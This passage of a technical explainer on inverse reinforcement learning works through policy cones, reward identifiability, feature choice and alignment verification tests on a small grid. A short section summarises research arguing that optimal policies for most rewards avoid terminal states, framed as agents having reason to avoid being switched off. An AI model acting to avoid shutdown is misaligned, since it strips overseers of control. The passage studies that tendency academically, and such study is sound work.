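The demonstration thus rules out 94% of directions. Some of the wide cones contain surprising weights. For example, (−1, 0) gives a reward of −1 for white cells and 0 for grey ones, so the agent moves to the grey cell and stays there for a total reward of −1, rather than finishing the task for −1.81.

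Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, uses the normal fan to study agents whose rewards change over time. The paper covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and minimises losses, which reverses the signs but does not change the geometry. Its main point is that the size of a change in reward is a poor predictor of its effects. In the grid, moving from (−1, −3) to (−1, −300) keeps the demonstrated policy optimal because both points lie in its cone, but the much smaller move from (−1, −2.6) to (−1, −2.5) crosses a wall between cones and makes the short cut optimal.

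Hidajat measures the effect of such a crossing by how much an agent loses if it keeps its old best policy. For an agent that keeps to a single corner, this loss depends on both the length of the polygon's edge and how far the weights have turned. If weights of length 1 turn one degree past the wall between walking round and cutting through, an agent that still walks round loses about 0.04. One degree past the wall between staying put and staying in the grey cell, an agent that keeps its old policy loses 0.22, because those two corners are five times as far apart. An observer's guess that falls just outside the true cone therefore leads to a larger loss at some walls than at others.

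The same trigonometry gives the angle between any weights and the nearest wall. Its sine is the gap in value between the two policies, divided by the product of the length of w and the distance between the two points. Karwowski and colleagues prove a version of this for occupancy measures and use it to decide how far an agent can safely optimise a reward that is only roughly right. A person with weights (−1, −3) is 18.4° from the wall with staying put, but only 3.1° from the wall with cutting through. This person only narrowly prefers walking round to cutting through, but an observer cannot tell that from the route.

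### Sharp corners have wide cones

In two dimensions, the angle of the cone is 180° minus the angle of the corner, because each side of the cone is perpendicular to one of the two edges that meet there. The cone is thin when the edges nearly form a straight line, since its sides then point in nearly the same direction, and wide when the corner is sharp, since they then point in nearly opposite directions.

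The demonstrated corner is blunt, at 158.5°, because the policy has alternatives on both sides. Staying put gives more white and the same amount of grey, while cutting through gives less white but a little more grey. The demonstrated policy beats the first only if the agent dislikes white, and the second only if the agent dislikes grey much more than white. Only a narrow range of weights satisfies both conditions. Staying in the grey cell, by contrast, is at a sharp corner, so many different weights make it optimal.

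The agent's starting cell can change the corner, even when the policy stays the same. From the bottom-left cell, the achievable totals form a triangle with corners (1.9, 0), (10, 0) and (1.9, 8.1). The demonstrated policy is at (1.9, 0), where the triangle has a right angle, and its cone is the quarter of the plane that the start-based condition gave earlier. Going straight up to the terminal cell makes sense for anyone who dislikes both colours, whereas walking round from the top right makes sense only for certain ratios between the two dislikes.

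The cone's width also depends on the discount factor. For the walk round, the cone's angle is the arctangent of 1/(1 + γ² + γ³), which is 36.0° for γ = 0.5, 21.5° for γ = 0.9 and 18.7° for γ = 0.99. An agent that discounts less gives more weight to the penalty for the extra white cells at the end of the detour, so if it still takes the detour, its penalty for grey must be larger.

Because the cones fill the plane, their shares add up to 100%. With N corners the average share is 1/N, and this holds for any number of features. The grid's average is 25%, so the demonstrated policy's 6% is well below average. If the features distinguish more policies, the polytope usually gains corners and the average cone shrinks. But a single policy's share can be far from the average, since even a polytope with a thousand corners can have one sharp corner with a wide cone.

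### Four measures of width

In the plane, one angle describes a wedge completely. With more than two weights, "how wide" has several meanings. The dimension of a cone is the number of independent directions it contains. Its lineality space is the set of directions you can add to or subtract from any weights in the cone without leaving it. The share of directions is the fraction of all directions that fall inside the cone, and the angular width is the largest angle between two weight vectors in it.

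| Cone | Dimension | Dimension of lineality space | Share of directions | Angular width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, walk round | 2 of 2 | 0 | 6.0% | 21.5° |
| Grid, coin toss between two routes | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0% | 0° |
| Never-ending grid, walk round | 2 of 2 | 1 | 50% | 180° |
| All non-negative weights, ten features | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 90° |
| Wedge between two planes 1° apart, three features | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.3% | 180° |

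The last two rows show how far the measures can disagree. Suppose an observer has learned only that all d weights are non-negative. Each sign constraint halves the remaining directions, so the share that still fits is 2^(−d), or about one in a thousand for ten features and one in a million for twenty. Yet the weights that fit still include one vector that rewards only the first feature and another that rewards only the second, and these are 90° apart. An observer who reports the share will sound nearly certain but may be wrong about which features matter.

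The share is a reasonable way to compare policies within one weight space, since it is the chance that a random direction fits. Angular width is better for the worst case because it bounds the angle between any guess in the cone and the true weights. Rescaling a feature changes both measures but not the two dimensions.

The lineality space depends on the environment, the start and the features, but not on which policy the expert follows. If both w and −w belong to the cone, the demonstrated policy has both the highest and the lowest value under w, so all policies have equal value under w. In the never-ending grid, the lineality space consists of the constant rewards, and no demonstration from that start can reduce it.

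Karwowski and colleagues project each reward onto the directions in which policies can differ before measuring angles, so changes that don't affect the ranking of policies are not counted. The angle between two rewards is then zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. In the never-ending grid, the weights (1, −3) and (−1, −5) are 29.7° apart before projection. Because they differ only by a constant, both project to (2, −2), and the angle becomes zero. The whole half-plane projects to a single direction. Since the totals always add up to 10, the only thing left to learn about a person in this grid is whether they prefer white to grey.

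Brown and Niekum describe a method by Cakmak and Lopes for estimating the cone's share of directions. It draws random points from the cube in which each weight lies between −1 and 1 and finds the fraction that land in the cone. A cube extends further towards its corners than towards its sides, so this fraction is not quite the share of directions. For the walk round it is 4.9% instead of 6.0%. The difference is small here, but with many features almost no random points land in the cone, and the estimate drops to zero too early. It also drops to zero as soon as an expert shows two equally good actions in one state, because two opposite inequalities then force an equality and leave a set of dimension k − 1, which is too thin to contain any random point.

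Brown and Niekum tested the consequences on random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. The program added demonstrations until the estimated volume stopped falling, and a learner then inferred a reward from them. When the program used 10,000 random points to estimate the volume, it stopped after about four state-action pairs, and the learner chose wrong actions in 44% of states. With ten million points, it stopped after about eight pairs and the error fell to 19%, but the computation took nearly three hours. The estimate indicated little remaining uncertainty even though the learner still lacked much of the information it needed.

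### A free reward for every state and action

The normal cone has a simple explicit form in the tabular case, where each state and action has its own reward r(s, a) and no features tie these rewards together. For an expert who visits every state, the previous section built all the fitting rewards from a number V(s) for each state and a penalty for each action the expert does not take. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any expert, the same construction gives all the rewards under which that expert is optimal from the start, provided that every action in a state the expert never enters may also carry a penalty.

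The numbers V(s) come from the balance equations and the penalties from the rule against negative frequencies, the two conditions that define the occupancy polytope. Every policy satisfies the balance equations, so a reward built from them adds the same amount to every policy's value. These rewards have the form V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and are known as potential shaping. Along any path, the terms cancel in pairs until only V at the starting state remains, and the agent doesn't choose that state. These rewards form the cone's lineality space, a subspace with one dimension per state. The rule against negative frequencies holds with equality for each state-action pair the expert never uses. Lowering the reward for such a pair leaves the expert's value unchanged and can only lower the value of other policies, so each such pair adds a ray to the cone.

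In the grid, the demonstrated policy from the top-right start leaves 16 actions untaken: three in each of the four visited cells and all four in the grey cell. The reward weights have 20 dimensions, and the cone is a five-dimensional subspace plus 16 rays, one for each untaken action. If the agent could start in any of the five cells, it would also visit the grey cell and take one action there, leaving 15 rays.

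Using a feature-based reward restricts the choice to a slice of this larger space. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the fitting rewards in any restricted class are exactly those that also lie in the full cone. The rewards that depend only on the cell's colour form a plane, which intersects the 20-dimensional cone in the wedge w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0. None of the five free directions lies in that plane, so the two-weight cone has no lineality space.

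Comparing shares across these two settings is misleading. In the tabular setting, if the agent might start anywhere, all 1,024 deterministic policies are separate corners of the occupancy polytope, so their average share is 0.1%, compared with 25% for two weights. The smaller share does not mean that a demonstration determines 20 free rewards more precisely than two weights. The tabular cone contains a five-dimensional subspace of rewards that no behaviour from that start distribution can distinguish, so its angular width is 180°.

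Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's full theorem also covers experts who must obey safety limits. Each limit the expert has reached adds another ray. In the grid example, the person who tosses a coin between the two routes averages 0.45 grey. Without a limit, the only weights that fit are multiples of (−1, −2.539). If a rule forbids averages above 0.45, it cuts off the top of the polygon, and the coin-tosser's point becomes a sharp corner with a cone of 158.5°. That cone includes the weights of someone who would always cut through if the rule allowed it, and even of someone who loves grey. An observer who doesn't know about the rule would wrongly conclude that the person values the two routes equally.

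If the expert also values randomness for its own sake, it takes every action some of the time, so the rays for untaken actions disappear, but the rays from safety limits remain.

### How many rewards make a policy optimal?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study a closely related question, starting from rewards rather than demonstrations. They wanted to know whether most goals would give an intelligent agent reason to avoid being switched off. Given a probability distribution over rewards, they define an action's optimality probability as the chance that some optimal policy takes it. If the distribution favours no direction in weight space, a policy's optimality probability equals its share of directions.

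In the grid, going left from the top-right cell is optimal for 56.5% of weight directions, because both cutting through and staying in the grey cell begin that way. Going down is optimal for the other 43.5%. Reaching the terminal cell is optimal for only 23.4%, so for a randomly chosen pair of weights, it is usually optimal never to reach it. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' conclusion that avoiding a terminal state is optimal for most rewards, though they prove it for agents that maximise average reward and keep receiving reward in the terminal state.

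These percentages depend heavily on the distribution. If the observer already knows that people dislike both colours, and treats all directions with two negative weights as equally likely, then reaching the terminal cell is optimal for 94% of them instead of 23%, and the demonstrated policy's share rises from 6% to 24%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and point out that a distribution concentrated on one reward can make any chosen state attractive.

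Their solution is to compare each reward with its permutations, the rewards obtained by swapping the values of different states. They prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then for any distribution over rewards, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. The same argument applies to the grid's two weights. Swapping any pair of weights under which going left is not optimal gives a pair under which it is. For example, (−1, −3) becomes (−3, −1), and (1, −3) becomes (−3, 1). So whatever distribution the observer starts from, at least as many of its permutations favour going left as favour not going left. As Turner and colleagues note, this method counts all permutations equally, whereas people who design rewards are more likely to choose some than others.

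Turner and colleagues also set aside behaviours that are not uniquely optimal under any reward. Their example is an agent that alternates forever between two states when it could equally well stay in either. The agent at (5.26, 4.74) in the grid is similar. It is optimal only when the two weights are equal and not negative, and then it ties with every other policy that never finishes. This is consistent with the result that all deterministic policies are corners of the occupancy polytope, because Turner and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state. If rewards also depended on actions, they could favour moving back and forth specifically.

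A demonstration with a lower optimality probability is more informative to an observer who has no prior opinion about the weights. Seeing someone settle in the grey cell forever rules out 61% of weight directions, while seeing someone walk around it rules out 94%.

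## Does every weight vector in the cone reproduce the demonstrated behaviour?

No, because a weight vector belongs to the policy cone if the demonstrated policy is optimal under it, and other policies may be optimal too. An agent that optimises those weights can follow any of these optimal policies, including some that the demonstrator would consider bad.

With all-zero weights, every policy ties, so a learner might walk into the grey cell and stay there. Ties also occur on the boundary of the cone, where at least one inequality holds with equality. In the grid, the boundary consists of two rays, the multiples of (0, −1) and of (−1, −2.539).

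Under the weights (0, −1), white cells give zero reward, so walking round the grey cell and staying put by pushing against the wall for ever both have value 0. Of the 1,024 deterministic policies, 432 are optimal from every cell, because all plans that never enter the grey cell are equally good. If the demonstrator's true weights are (−1, −4), walking round has value −4.10 and staying put has value −10, so a learner who stays put loses 5.9 in value.

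| Learner's weights | Optimal from the top right | Worst loss if the true weights are (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | everything | 32.9 |
| (0, −1) | any plan that avoids grey | 5.9 |
| (−1, −2.539) | walk round, cut through | 1.3 |
| (−1, −5) | walk round | 0 |

### Where Proposition 1 fails

Brown and Niekum measure a learner's error by its policy loss, which is the value of the teacher's policy minus the value of the learner's policy, both under the teacher's true weights. They claim in Proposition 1 that a learner has zero loss if its weights lie in the policy cone and its reward is not the same in every state. The weights (0, −1) are a counterexample. They lie in the cone and give white and grey different rewards, yet a learner with these weights can have a loss of 5.9.

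The proposition does not follow directly from the definition of the cone, although Brown and Niekum say it does. The definition guarantees only that the teacher's policy is optimal under the learner's weights, whereas zero loss requires the learner's policy to be optimal under the teacher's weights.

The proposition still fails under their convention for ties, which is that a randomised optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions. Under the weights (0, −1), such a learner moves randomly over the white cells until it reaches the terminal cell. Starting from the top right, it collects 8.78 white on average, so its loss is still 4.7 if the true weights are (−1, −4).

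Excluding constant rewards removes very little. In the grid, the only constant reward in the cone is zero, so excluding it removes one point and leaves both boundary rays. If rewards can depend on actions, many more non-constant rewards are degenerate. Batra (2026) proves in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that every action is optimal in every state exactly when the reward is pure potential shaping, built from the numbers V(s) with no penalties. For example, suppose V is 1 in the top-right cell and 0 elsewhere. The agent then receives 1 for leaving that cell, 0.1 for pushing against its walls and −0.9 for entering it. Although these rewards vary greatly, every plan from the top-right cell is worth exactly 1.

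How much this matters depends on how the learner chooses its weights. When the cone has full dimension, its boundary has measure zero, so a weight vector drawn at random from the cone would almost never lie on it. For state-action rewards, Batra shows that every reward in the cone has others arbitrarily close to it that make the policy uniquely optimal. Lowering the reward of every untaken action by a tiny amount is enough.

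But learners rarely choose weights at random. One that favours few non-zero weights would tend to choose (0, −1), the only direction in the grid's cone with a zero weight. In Brown and Niekum's experiments, the learner instead searched for the reward that made the demonstrations most probable, assuming that better actions are more likely. This favours rewards without ties, because a tied alternative would be as probable as the demonstrated action. When the demonstrations covered all the inequalities of the cone, the average loss in random 9-by-9 grids was only 0.001, and the learner chose wrong actions in 0.7% of states.

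### Consistent and aligned rewards

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use the same grid to point out that the cone includes rewards whose optimal policies differ from the demonstrated one. They wanted a short test that a person could use to check whether a robot has acceptable goals. Their name for the policy cone is the consistent reward set. They replace it with the aligned reward set, which contains every reward R′ whose optimal policies are all optimal under the person's reward R:

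OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

OPT(R) is the set of policies that are optimal under R from every state. A robot that optimises an aligned reward can break ties in any way without loss to the person.

Their main lemma gives a sufficient condition for alignment. Let π be an optimal policy under R. For each state s, take every action a that is optimal there under R and every action b that is not. If the robot's weights w′ satisfy

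w′·(μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) > 0

for all these combinations, then the robot's reward is aligned. These are Ng and Russell's inequalities, except that they are strict and don't compare two optimal actions with each other.

First, no one-step change to π improves it under w′, so π is also optimal for the robot. Second, this makes the totals the robot's optimal values, so each b is strictly worse than each a. The robot's optimal policies therefore never take an action that is suboptimal for the person.

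The first step has a gap if the person is indifferent between two actions. Suppose someone can take a cake worth 1 or enter a room with two boxes that are worthless to them. Their policy is to take the cake, and to open the left box if they are ever in the room. A robot that values the cake at 1, the left box at 0 and the right box at 10 satisfies the lemma's inequalities, because the feature totals for entering the room assume that the agent opens the left box. But the robot's best plan is to skip the cake, enter the room and open the right box.

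The gap closes if w′ must also make the action that π takes at least as good as the person's other optimal actions. Ties between actions with identical feature totals are harmless, since those actions tie under all weights. Any other tie depends on the exact values of the person's weights, so randomly drawn weights almost never produce one.

A person with weights (−1, −4) has no ties in the grid. The fifteen strict inequalities reduce to w0 < 0 and w1 < 2.539w0, so the aligned set is the cone without its boundary.

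To turn the lemma into a test, Brown and colleagues stack the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix Δ and check whether every entry of Δw′ is positive. After removing redundant rows and rescaling, the grid's matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1):

| Robot's weights | Δw′ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −7) | (2, 1.92) | pass |
| (−1, −2) | (1, −0.54) | fail |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1) | fail |

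The tester computes Δ once and can then check any number of robots without computing their optimal policies. If a robot can report its reward in individual states but not its weights, the tester can recover the k weights by solving linear equations from at most k suitably chosen states. The tester can also ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers, and each answer gives one strict inequality on the weights.

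### How the tests performed in grid worlds

In one example, Brown and colleagues used a grid with a goal worth 50, white cells worth −1 and water worth −50. Two trajectory comparisons were enough to verify a robot. One checked that it would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other that it would rather cross white cells than water.

A larger experiment then varied the grid size and the number of features. Each combination had 50 grids with randomly placed features and random true weights. Another 50 weight vectors, drawn at random, were used to create robots, and the experiment measured how often misaligned robots passed each test.

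| What the tester asks | Number of questions | Misaligned robots that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | one | none |
| Preferences between trajectories | more than one | none |
| Actions along informative trajectories | fewer than for critical states | very few |
| Actions in states with non-redundant inequalities | few | some |
| Actions in "critical" states | grows with the grid | depends on the threshold |

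A state is critical if its best action beats the average action by more than a chosen threshold, which was 0.2 here. The number of critical states grew with the size of the grid even when the number of features stayed the same.

Ties are one reason a robot's actions are weaker evidence of alignment than its weights. In the two-row grid, a robot with weights (0, −1) that breaks ties at random has a one-in-three chance of answering "down" in the top-right cell and passing a single question there. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the robot may randomise and the tester assumes nothing about its policy.

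The experiment shows that testing the weights takes little compute, but it doesn't show that the strict inequalities matter. Random weight vectors almost never fall exactly on a boundary, so non-strict inequalities would have given the same results. The accuracy figures also count only misaligned robots that pass the test, not aligned robots that fail it. Brown and colleagues also claim that two specially built environments are enough to check a robot approximately in all environments with the same states and reward.

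### Interior weights are safe where the demonstration took place

A learner that must choose one weight vector should choose it from the interior of the cone. If the cone has full dimension, an interior vector satisfies every non-trivial inequality strictly. If the cone has lower dimension, such as a single ray, an interior vector satisfies an inequality with equality only if every vector in the cone does.

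A learner that picks a vector w in the interior of the cone has zero loss whatever the true weights w\* are. Because w is in the interior, u = w − εw\* is also in the cone for some small ε > 0, so the demonstrated policy is optimal under both u and w\*. Since w = u + εw\*, any policy that ties with the demonstrated one under w must tie with it under both. Every policy that is optimal under w is therefore optimal under w\*. Replacing "not constant" with "in the interior" makes Proposition 1 correct.

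A learner can have zero loss without behaving exactly as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator tosses a coin between walking round and cutting through, a learner with interior weights might always walk round. It would still have zero loss, because the demonstrator values both routes equally.

The guarantee holds only for the environment and starting states of the demonstration. Both (−1, −3) and (−1, −10) are in the interior of the grid's cone, but in the earlier variant with the blocked cell, a person with weights (−1, −10) would lose 5.6 in value if the learner used (−1, −3).

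It also assumes that the learner plans perfectly. Under the interior weights (−0.01, −1), walking round beats staying put by only 0.06. A planner with an error of that size might stay put, and a person with weights (−1, −4) would again lose 5.9. So it is better to choose weights well away from the boundary.

Fixing the scale of the reward does not ensure that every weight vector in the cone reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. The normalisation that Kim and colleagues use excludes the zero reward but still allows an equal reward for every state-action pair. In the never-ending tasks they study, every policy is optimal under that reward. Ng and Russell instead added an optimisation criterion to choose among the rewards that fit, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Maximising the smallest margin by which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives is one criterion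 that picks an interior point of the cone whenever a positive margin is possible.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

The learner can also stay away from the boundary by taking the average, or centroid, of the weight vectors in the cone. Because the cone is infinite, the learner must first restrict it to a bounded region. In the grid, the average of all weight vectors in the cone with length at most 1 points in the direction (−1, −5.27), midway between the two boundary rays. If the learner instead limits each weight to between −1 and 1, the direction is (−1, −5.08). Both vectors are in the interior, but they differ because the centroid depends on the region.

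In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli give a reason for averaging the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Their learner must act in a new environment and minimise its average loss over those rewards. For each reward, the loss is the best achievable value minus the value of the learner's policy. The best achievable value doesn't depend on the learner's policy, and the policy's value is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss is the same as finding the best policy for the average reward.

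The choice of region affects which rewards dominate this average. Lazzati and Metelli prove that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can give some policies a larger volume of fitting rewards than others. To avoid this bias, they use the earlier construction from numbers V(s) and penalties, letting the V(s) range symmetrically around zero and the penalties range from zero to a fixed maximum. They adjust the range of V(s) for each policy so that all deterministic policies get the same volume.

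The average then has a simple form. The V(s) terms cancel and each penalty averages half its maximum. After rescaling, the centroid is

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visits
- 0 for any other action in such a state
- 1/|A| for every action in a state the expert never visits.

The last value arises because, without data, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be the one without a penalty. Lazzati and Metelli prove that any policy optimal for the centroid in the demonstration environment is also optimal for the expert's true reward.

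The paper's rescaling adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless in the never-ending tasks the paper studies but not in the grid, where the task ends. If a learner earns 1 for each demonstrated move and nothing after the task ends, it does better by moving back and forth between the bottom-left and bottom-middle cells forever than by finishing. From the bottom-left cell, moving back and forth is worth 4.74 and finishing is worth 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes walking round the best plan again, because demonstrated moves then earn 0 and all others earn a negative reward.

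Lazzati and Metelli tried the centroid on a 10-by-10 grid where the expert moved right for a few cells and then stopped. The new environment reversed the arrow actions, so "left" moved the agent right. They compared the centroid's policy with a mimic, the policy whose discounted state-action frequencies came closest to the expert's. The two policies were similar, and under both the agent tried to replay the expert's actions. The main difference was that the centroid weighted all visited states equally, while the mimic gave more weight to states where the expert had spent more time. The experiment compared behaviours, so it does not show how much either policy would lose under a known true reward.

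A more cautious rule is to minimise the largest loss instead of the average. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that a learner that follows this rule and has to output a reward chooses the Chebyshev centre of the fitting set, the point whose greatest distance to any member is smallest. They find that the centre can lie outside the set. This cannot happen when the set is closed, bounded and convex and distance is Euclidean. For the grid's weights of length at most 1, the centre points in the same direction as the average, (−1, −5.27). In their work on centroids, they argue that the worst-case rule can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

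The closed-form centroid applies only when each state and action has its own reward. Because the V(s) terms average to zero, the centroid doesn't rank one visited place above another, so it is the same whether an expert moves right to reach a shop or simply likes moving right. The average over the grid's two colour weights, (−1, −5.27), does rank places, because it penalises grey cells about five times as much as white ones wherever they are.

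## How does the choice of features change the cone?

The environment and the demonstrated policy determine which rewards fit before anyone chooses features. Give every state its own free reward, and let K be the set of all reward vectors R that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities. A feature matrix Φ turns the weights w into the reward vector Φw, so the weights fit exactly when that vector lies in K:

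policy cone for Φ = { w : Φw ∈ K }

The vectors Φw form a subspace, and the choice of features determines which subspace intersects K. Two observers who watch the same policy but describe the states differently therefore get different subsets of K.

In the grid, K has six dimensions, one for each cell. It is easiest to describe through V, the value of the demonstrated policy from each cell. The fifteen inequalities reduce to five:

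V(terminal) ≥ V(bottom left) ≥ V(bottom middle) ≥ V(bottom right)

V(bottom right) ≥ V(top right) and V(bottom right) ≥ V(grey)

With the white and grey features, the cone is the intersection of K with a plane. On that plane, four of the five inequalities become w0 ≤ 0 and the fifth becomes w1 ≤ 2.539w0. Together they define the wedge from the earlier sections.

### Changing the units

Suppose an observer records the grey feature as 10 instead of 1. A grey weight of −0.3 then gives the same reward that −3 gave before. The same rewards still fit the demonstrations, but the wedge of weights becomes much wider.

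| Feature value in the grey cell | Condition on the grey weight | Angle | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 25.39w0 | 2.3° | 0.6% |
| 1 | at most 2.539w0 | 21.5° | 6.0% |
| 10 | at most 0.254w0 | 75.8° | 21.0% |

For any invertible matrix M, the features ΦM with weights M⁻¹w give the same reward as the features Φ with weights w. The observer can give the grid's wedge any angle strictly between 0° and 180° by mixing features as well as rescaling them.

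An invertible change of features preserves the dimension of the cone, the dimension of its lineality space and its number of facets (flat sides). It also keeps interior rewards in the interior, so a learner that picks an interior point still has zero loss where the demonstration took place.

The share of directions in the cone changes with the units, because "all directions are equally likely" describes a different belief in each set of units. In the original units, a randomly drawn person typically cares roughly equally about grey and white cells. In the tenfold units, a person drawn the same way typically cares ten times as much about grey cells as about white ones. Both 6.0% and 21.0% are correct for their own prior, so a reported share means little unless the observer also states the distribution over rewards.

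One way to avoid the dependence on units is to measure the angle between reward vectors instead of weight vectors. The rewards on the two sides of the wedge are 41.4° apart in any basis. But this measure counts every cell equally, so splitting a white cell in two would change the angle.

Units also affect a learner that averages the fitting weights. Averaging over weights of length at most 1 makes grey 5.27 times as bad as white in the original units and 12.9 times as bad in the tenfold units. The two learners behave identically in the grid, but they can differ when the way round is longer. If the white route had eleven cells, the first learner would cut through grey. The second would never cut through, because even an endless walk over white has a total penalty of only 10, while the short cut has a penalty of 13.4.

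Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, noticed a related weakness in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's, and closeness depends on the units. If the observer matches totals to within 0.1 in the original units, an error in the grey total lowers the reward of a person with weights (−1, −3) by at most 0.3. If the observer records a grey cell as 0.1, the same tolerance allows the true grey total to be off by 1, which can lower the reward by 3.

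Neu and Szepesvári tested this on 10-by-10 grids with five random features. They multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix, which keeps the true reward expressible, and measured the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's "max margin" method rose from 0.047 to 0.070. That rise is small next to the spread between runs, which was 0.148 with the original features. But Neu and Szepesvári judged from the learning curves that the change badly hurt the method's performance. Their own method measures each step by how much it changes the policy, not the weights, so it follows nearly the same path in any equivalent set of features. Its error was 0.005 before the change and rounded to zero after it.

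### Merging and dropping features

If every cell has the same weight c, the slice shrinks from the plane to the line w0 = w1 = c. The wedge requires c ≤ 0 and c ≤ 2.539c. The second inequality holds only if c ≥ 0, which leaves c = 0, so no non-zero common weight explains the detour.

The same collapse appears in the feature-expectation polytope. Using fewer features flattens the polytope, and a corner can end up in the interior. With one common feature, the polytope is a segment of total discounted cell counts, from 2.71 for the short cut to 10 for staying put. The demonstrated walk is at 4.095, between these endpoints, so it is optimal only when the weight is zero.

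Other choices of features give other results:

| Features | Rewards that fit the demonstrated policy |
|---|---|
| One feature for all cells | only zero |
| White only | only zero |
| Grey only | any negative or zero weight on grey |
| White and grey | a wedge of 21.5° |
| Top row and bottom row | a wedge of 17.7° |

The grey-only basis leaves a single reward, up to scale, in which grey is bad and white is worth nothing. This is the boundary reward (0, −1) from the previous section, under which pushing against a wall forever is as good as finishing. If the person's true weights are (−1, −4), the basis excludes them and a learner can lose 5.9. Nothing in the calculation reveals this error, and an observer might take the single reward for a precise answer.

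The features in the last line of the table are worse. Let t be the reward of each cell in the top row, including the grey and terminal cells, and b the reward of each cell in the bottom row. The demonstrated policy is optimal from every cell when t is negative and b lies between 0.1t and 0.432t. With t = −1 and b = −0.2, for example, the person walks round because they dislike the top row, and the colour is irrelevant.

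The wedge for rows is even narrower than the wedge for colours, and the two have no reward in common except zero. If the grey cell becomes white, a person with colour weights (−1, −3) takes the short cut, because every cell now has the same reward for them. A person with row weights (−1, −0.2) still walks round. The two bases therefore lead to opposite predictions, even though both confine the weights tightly.

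### Adding features

If a new set of features can express everything the old one could, the old slice lies inside the new one. Adding features therefore never removes a fitting reward, and usually it adds dimensions. In the grid, for optimality from every cell:

| Features | Weights | Dimension of cone | Dimension of lineality space | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells alike | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
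| White, grey | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| White, grey, terminal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Each cell separately | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Each action in each of the five other cells | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Take the third row. Most people would give the terminal cell a weight of its own, since reaching it may be the purpose of the journey. If g is its reward, the conditions become

w0 ≤ 0.1g and w1 ≤ 2.71w0 − 0.171g.

The observer can no longer tell whether the person likes or dislikes white cells. A person with a reward of 1 for white, −1 for grey and 20 for the terminal cell is also consistent with the demonstration. From the top right, walking round is worth 16.6 to them, cutting through 16.3 and staying put only 10. With two weights, the demonstration determined the sign of w0 only because the basis gave the terminal cell the same reward as any other white cell.

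The share of directions does not reflect this change. It falls slightly, from 6.0% to 5.6%, because the two planes meet at 20.3°, while the angular width jumps from 21.5° to 180°.

It jumps because the new cone contains a whole line, the multiples of (0.1, 0.1, 1). With the weights (0.1, 0.1, 1), the agent receives 0.1 for every cell and 1 at the end, so its discounted total is always 1, even if it never finishes. The cone contains such a line whenever some combination of features has the same total under every policy. Together these lines form the cone's lineality space, whose dimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the feature-expectation polytope, here 3 − 2 = 1.

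A line can also come from plain redundancy. Suppose the observer adds an "any cell" feature to white and grey. Raising the white and grey weights by 1 and lowering the new weight by 1 leaves the reward of every cell unchanged. This line is harmless in every environment, because all the weights along it describe the same reward, and deleting one feature removes it. (Features that are merely correlated in the data cause a different problem, unstable estimates.)

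Features that the agent cannot influence add lines to the cone, and the weights along each line give different rewards. If the state records the weather, and the weather changes regardless of what the agent does, then every policy collects the same expected amount of sunshine. Two people who differ only in whether they like sunshine would walk the same route. Their preferences would show only where they could affect how much sunshine they get, such as by choosing between a sunny path and a shaded one.

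The terminal-cell line lies between these cases. It makes no difference in any layout that keeps the same discount factor and ending rule, but it does when the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.5, the weights (0.1, 0.1, 1) make the short cut worth 0.40, the walk round 0.25 and staying put 0.20. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that for any reward there is another that differs from it only by potential shaping under one discount factor, but ranks policies very differently under another.

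### When only the zero reward fits

Some bases are too small to contain any useful reward that makes the expert optimal. For these, Ng and Russell relaxed their inequalities by replacing them with a penalty, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain.

According to Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, the method chooses the weights that maximize a sum of margins over a sample of states. Each margin is the amount by which the expert's action beats the best alternative, and negative margins are doubled.

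This can still give an answer of zero, as it does on the grid with one common weight c between −1 and 1 when the sample includes all five cells where the agent acts. At c = −1, four cells contribute 0.9, 0.9, 0.729 and 0. In the top-right cell, the demonstrated move is worth 1.539 less than the short cut, which doubling turns into −3.078. The total is −0.55, so the method chooses c = 0, where the total is zero. Without the doubling, the total at c = −1 would be 0.99, and the method would choose that weight, which explains every cell except the top-right one. If the sample left out that cell, the method would choose c = −1 even with the doubling.

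In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) looked for a general condition under which the cone contains only the zero vector. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s, a) of states and actions. Tasks last a fixed number of steps, and the weights may differ from step to step. The optimal long-run value of each action is then also a weighted sum of its features. If the expert is optimal, the weights in this sum must give the expert's action at least as high a value as any other action in every state the expert visits.

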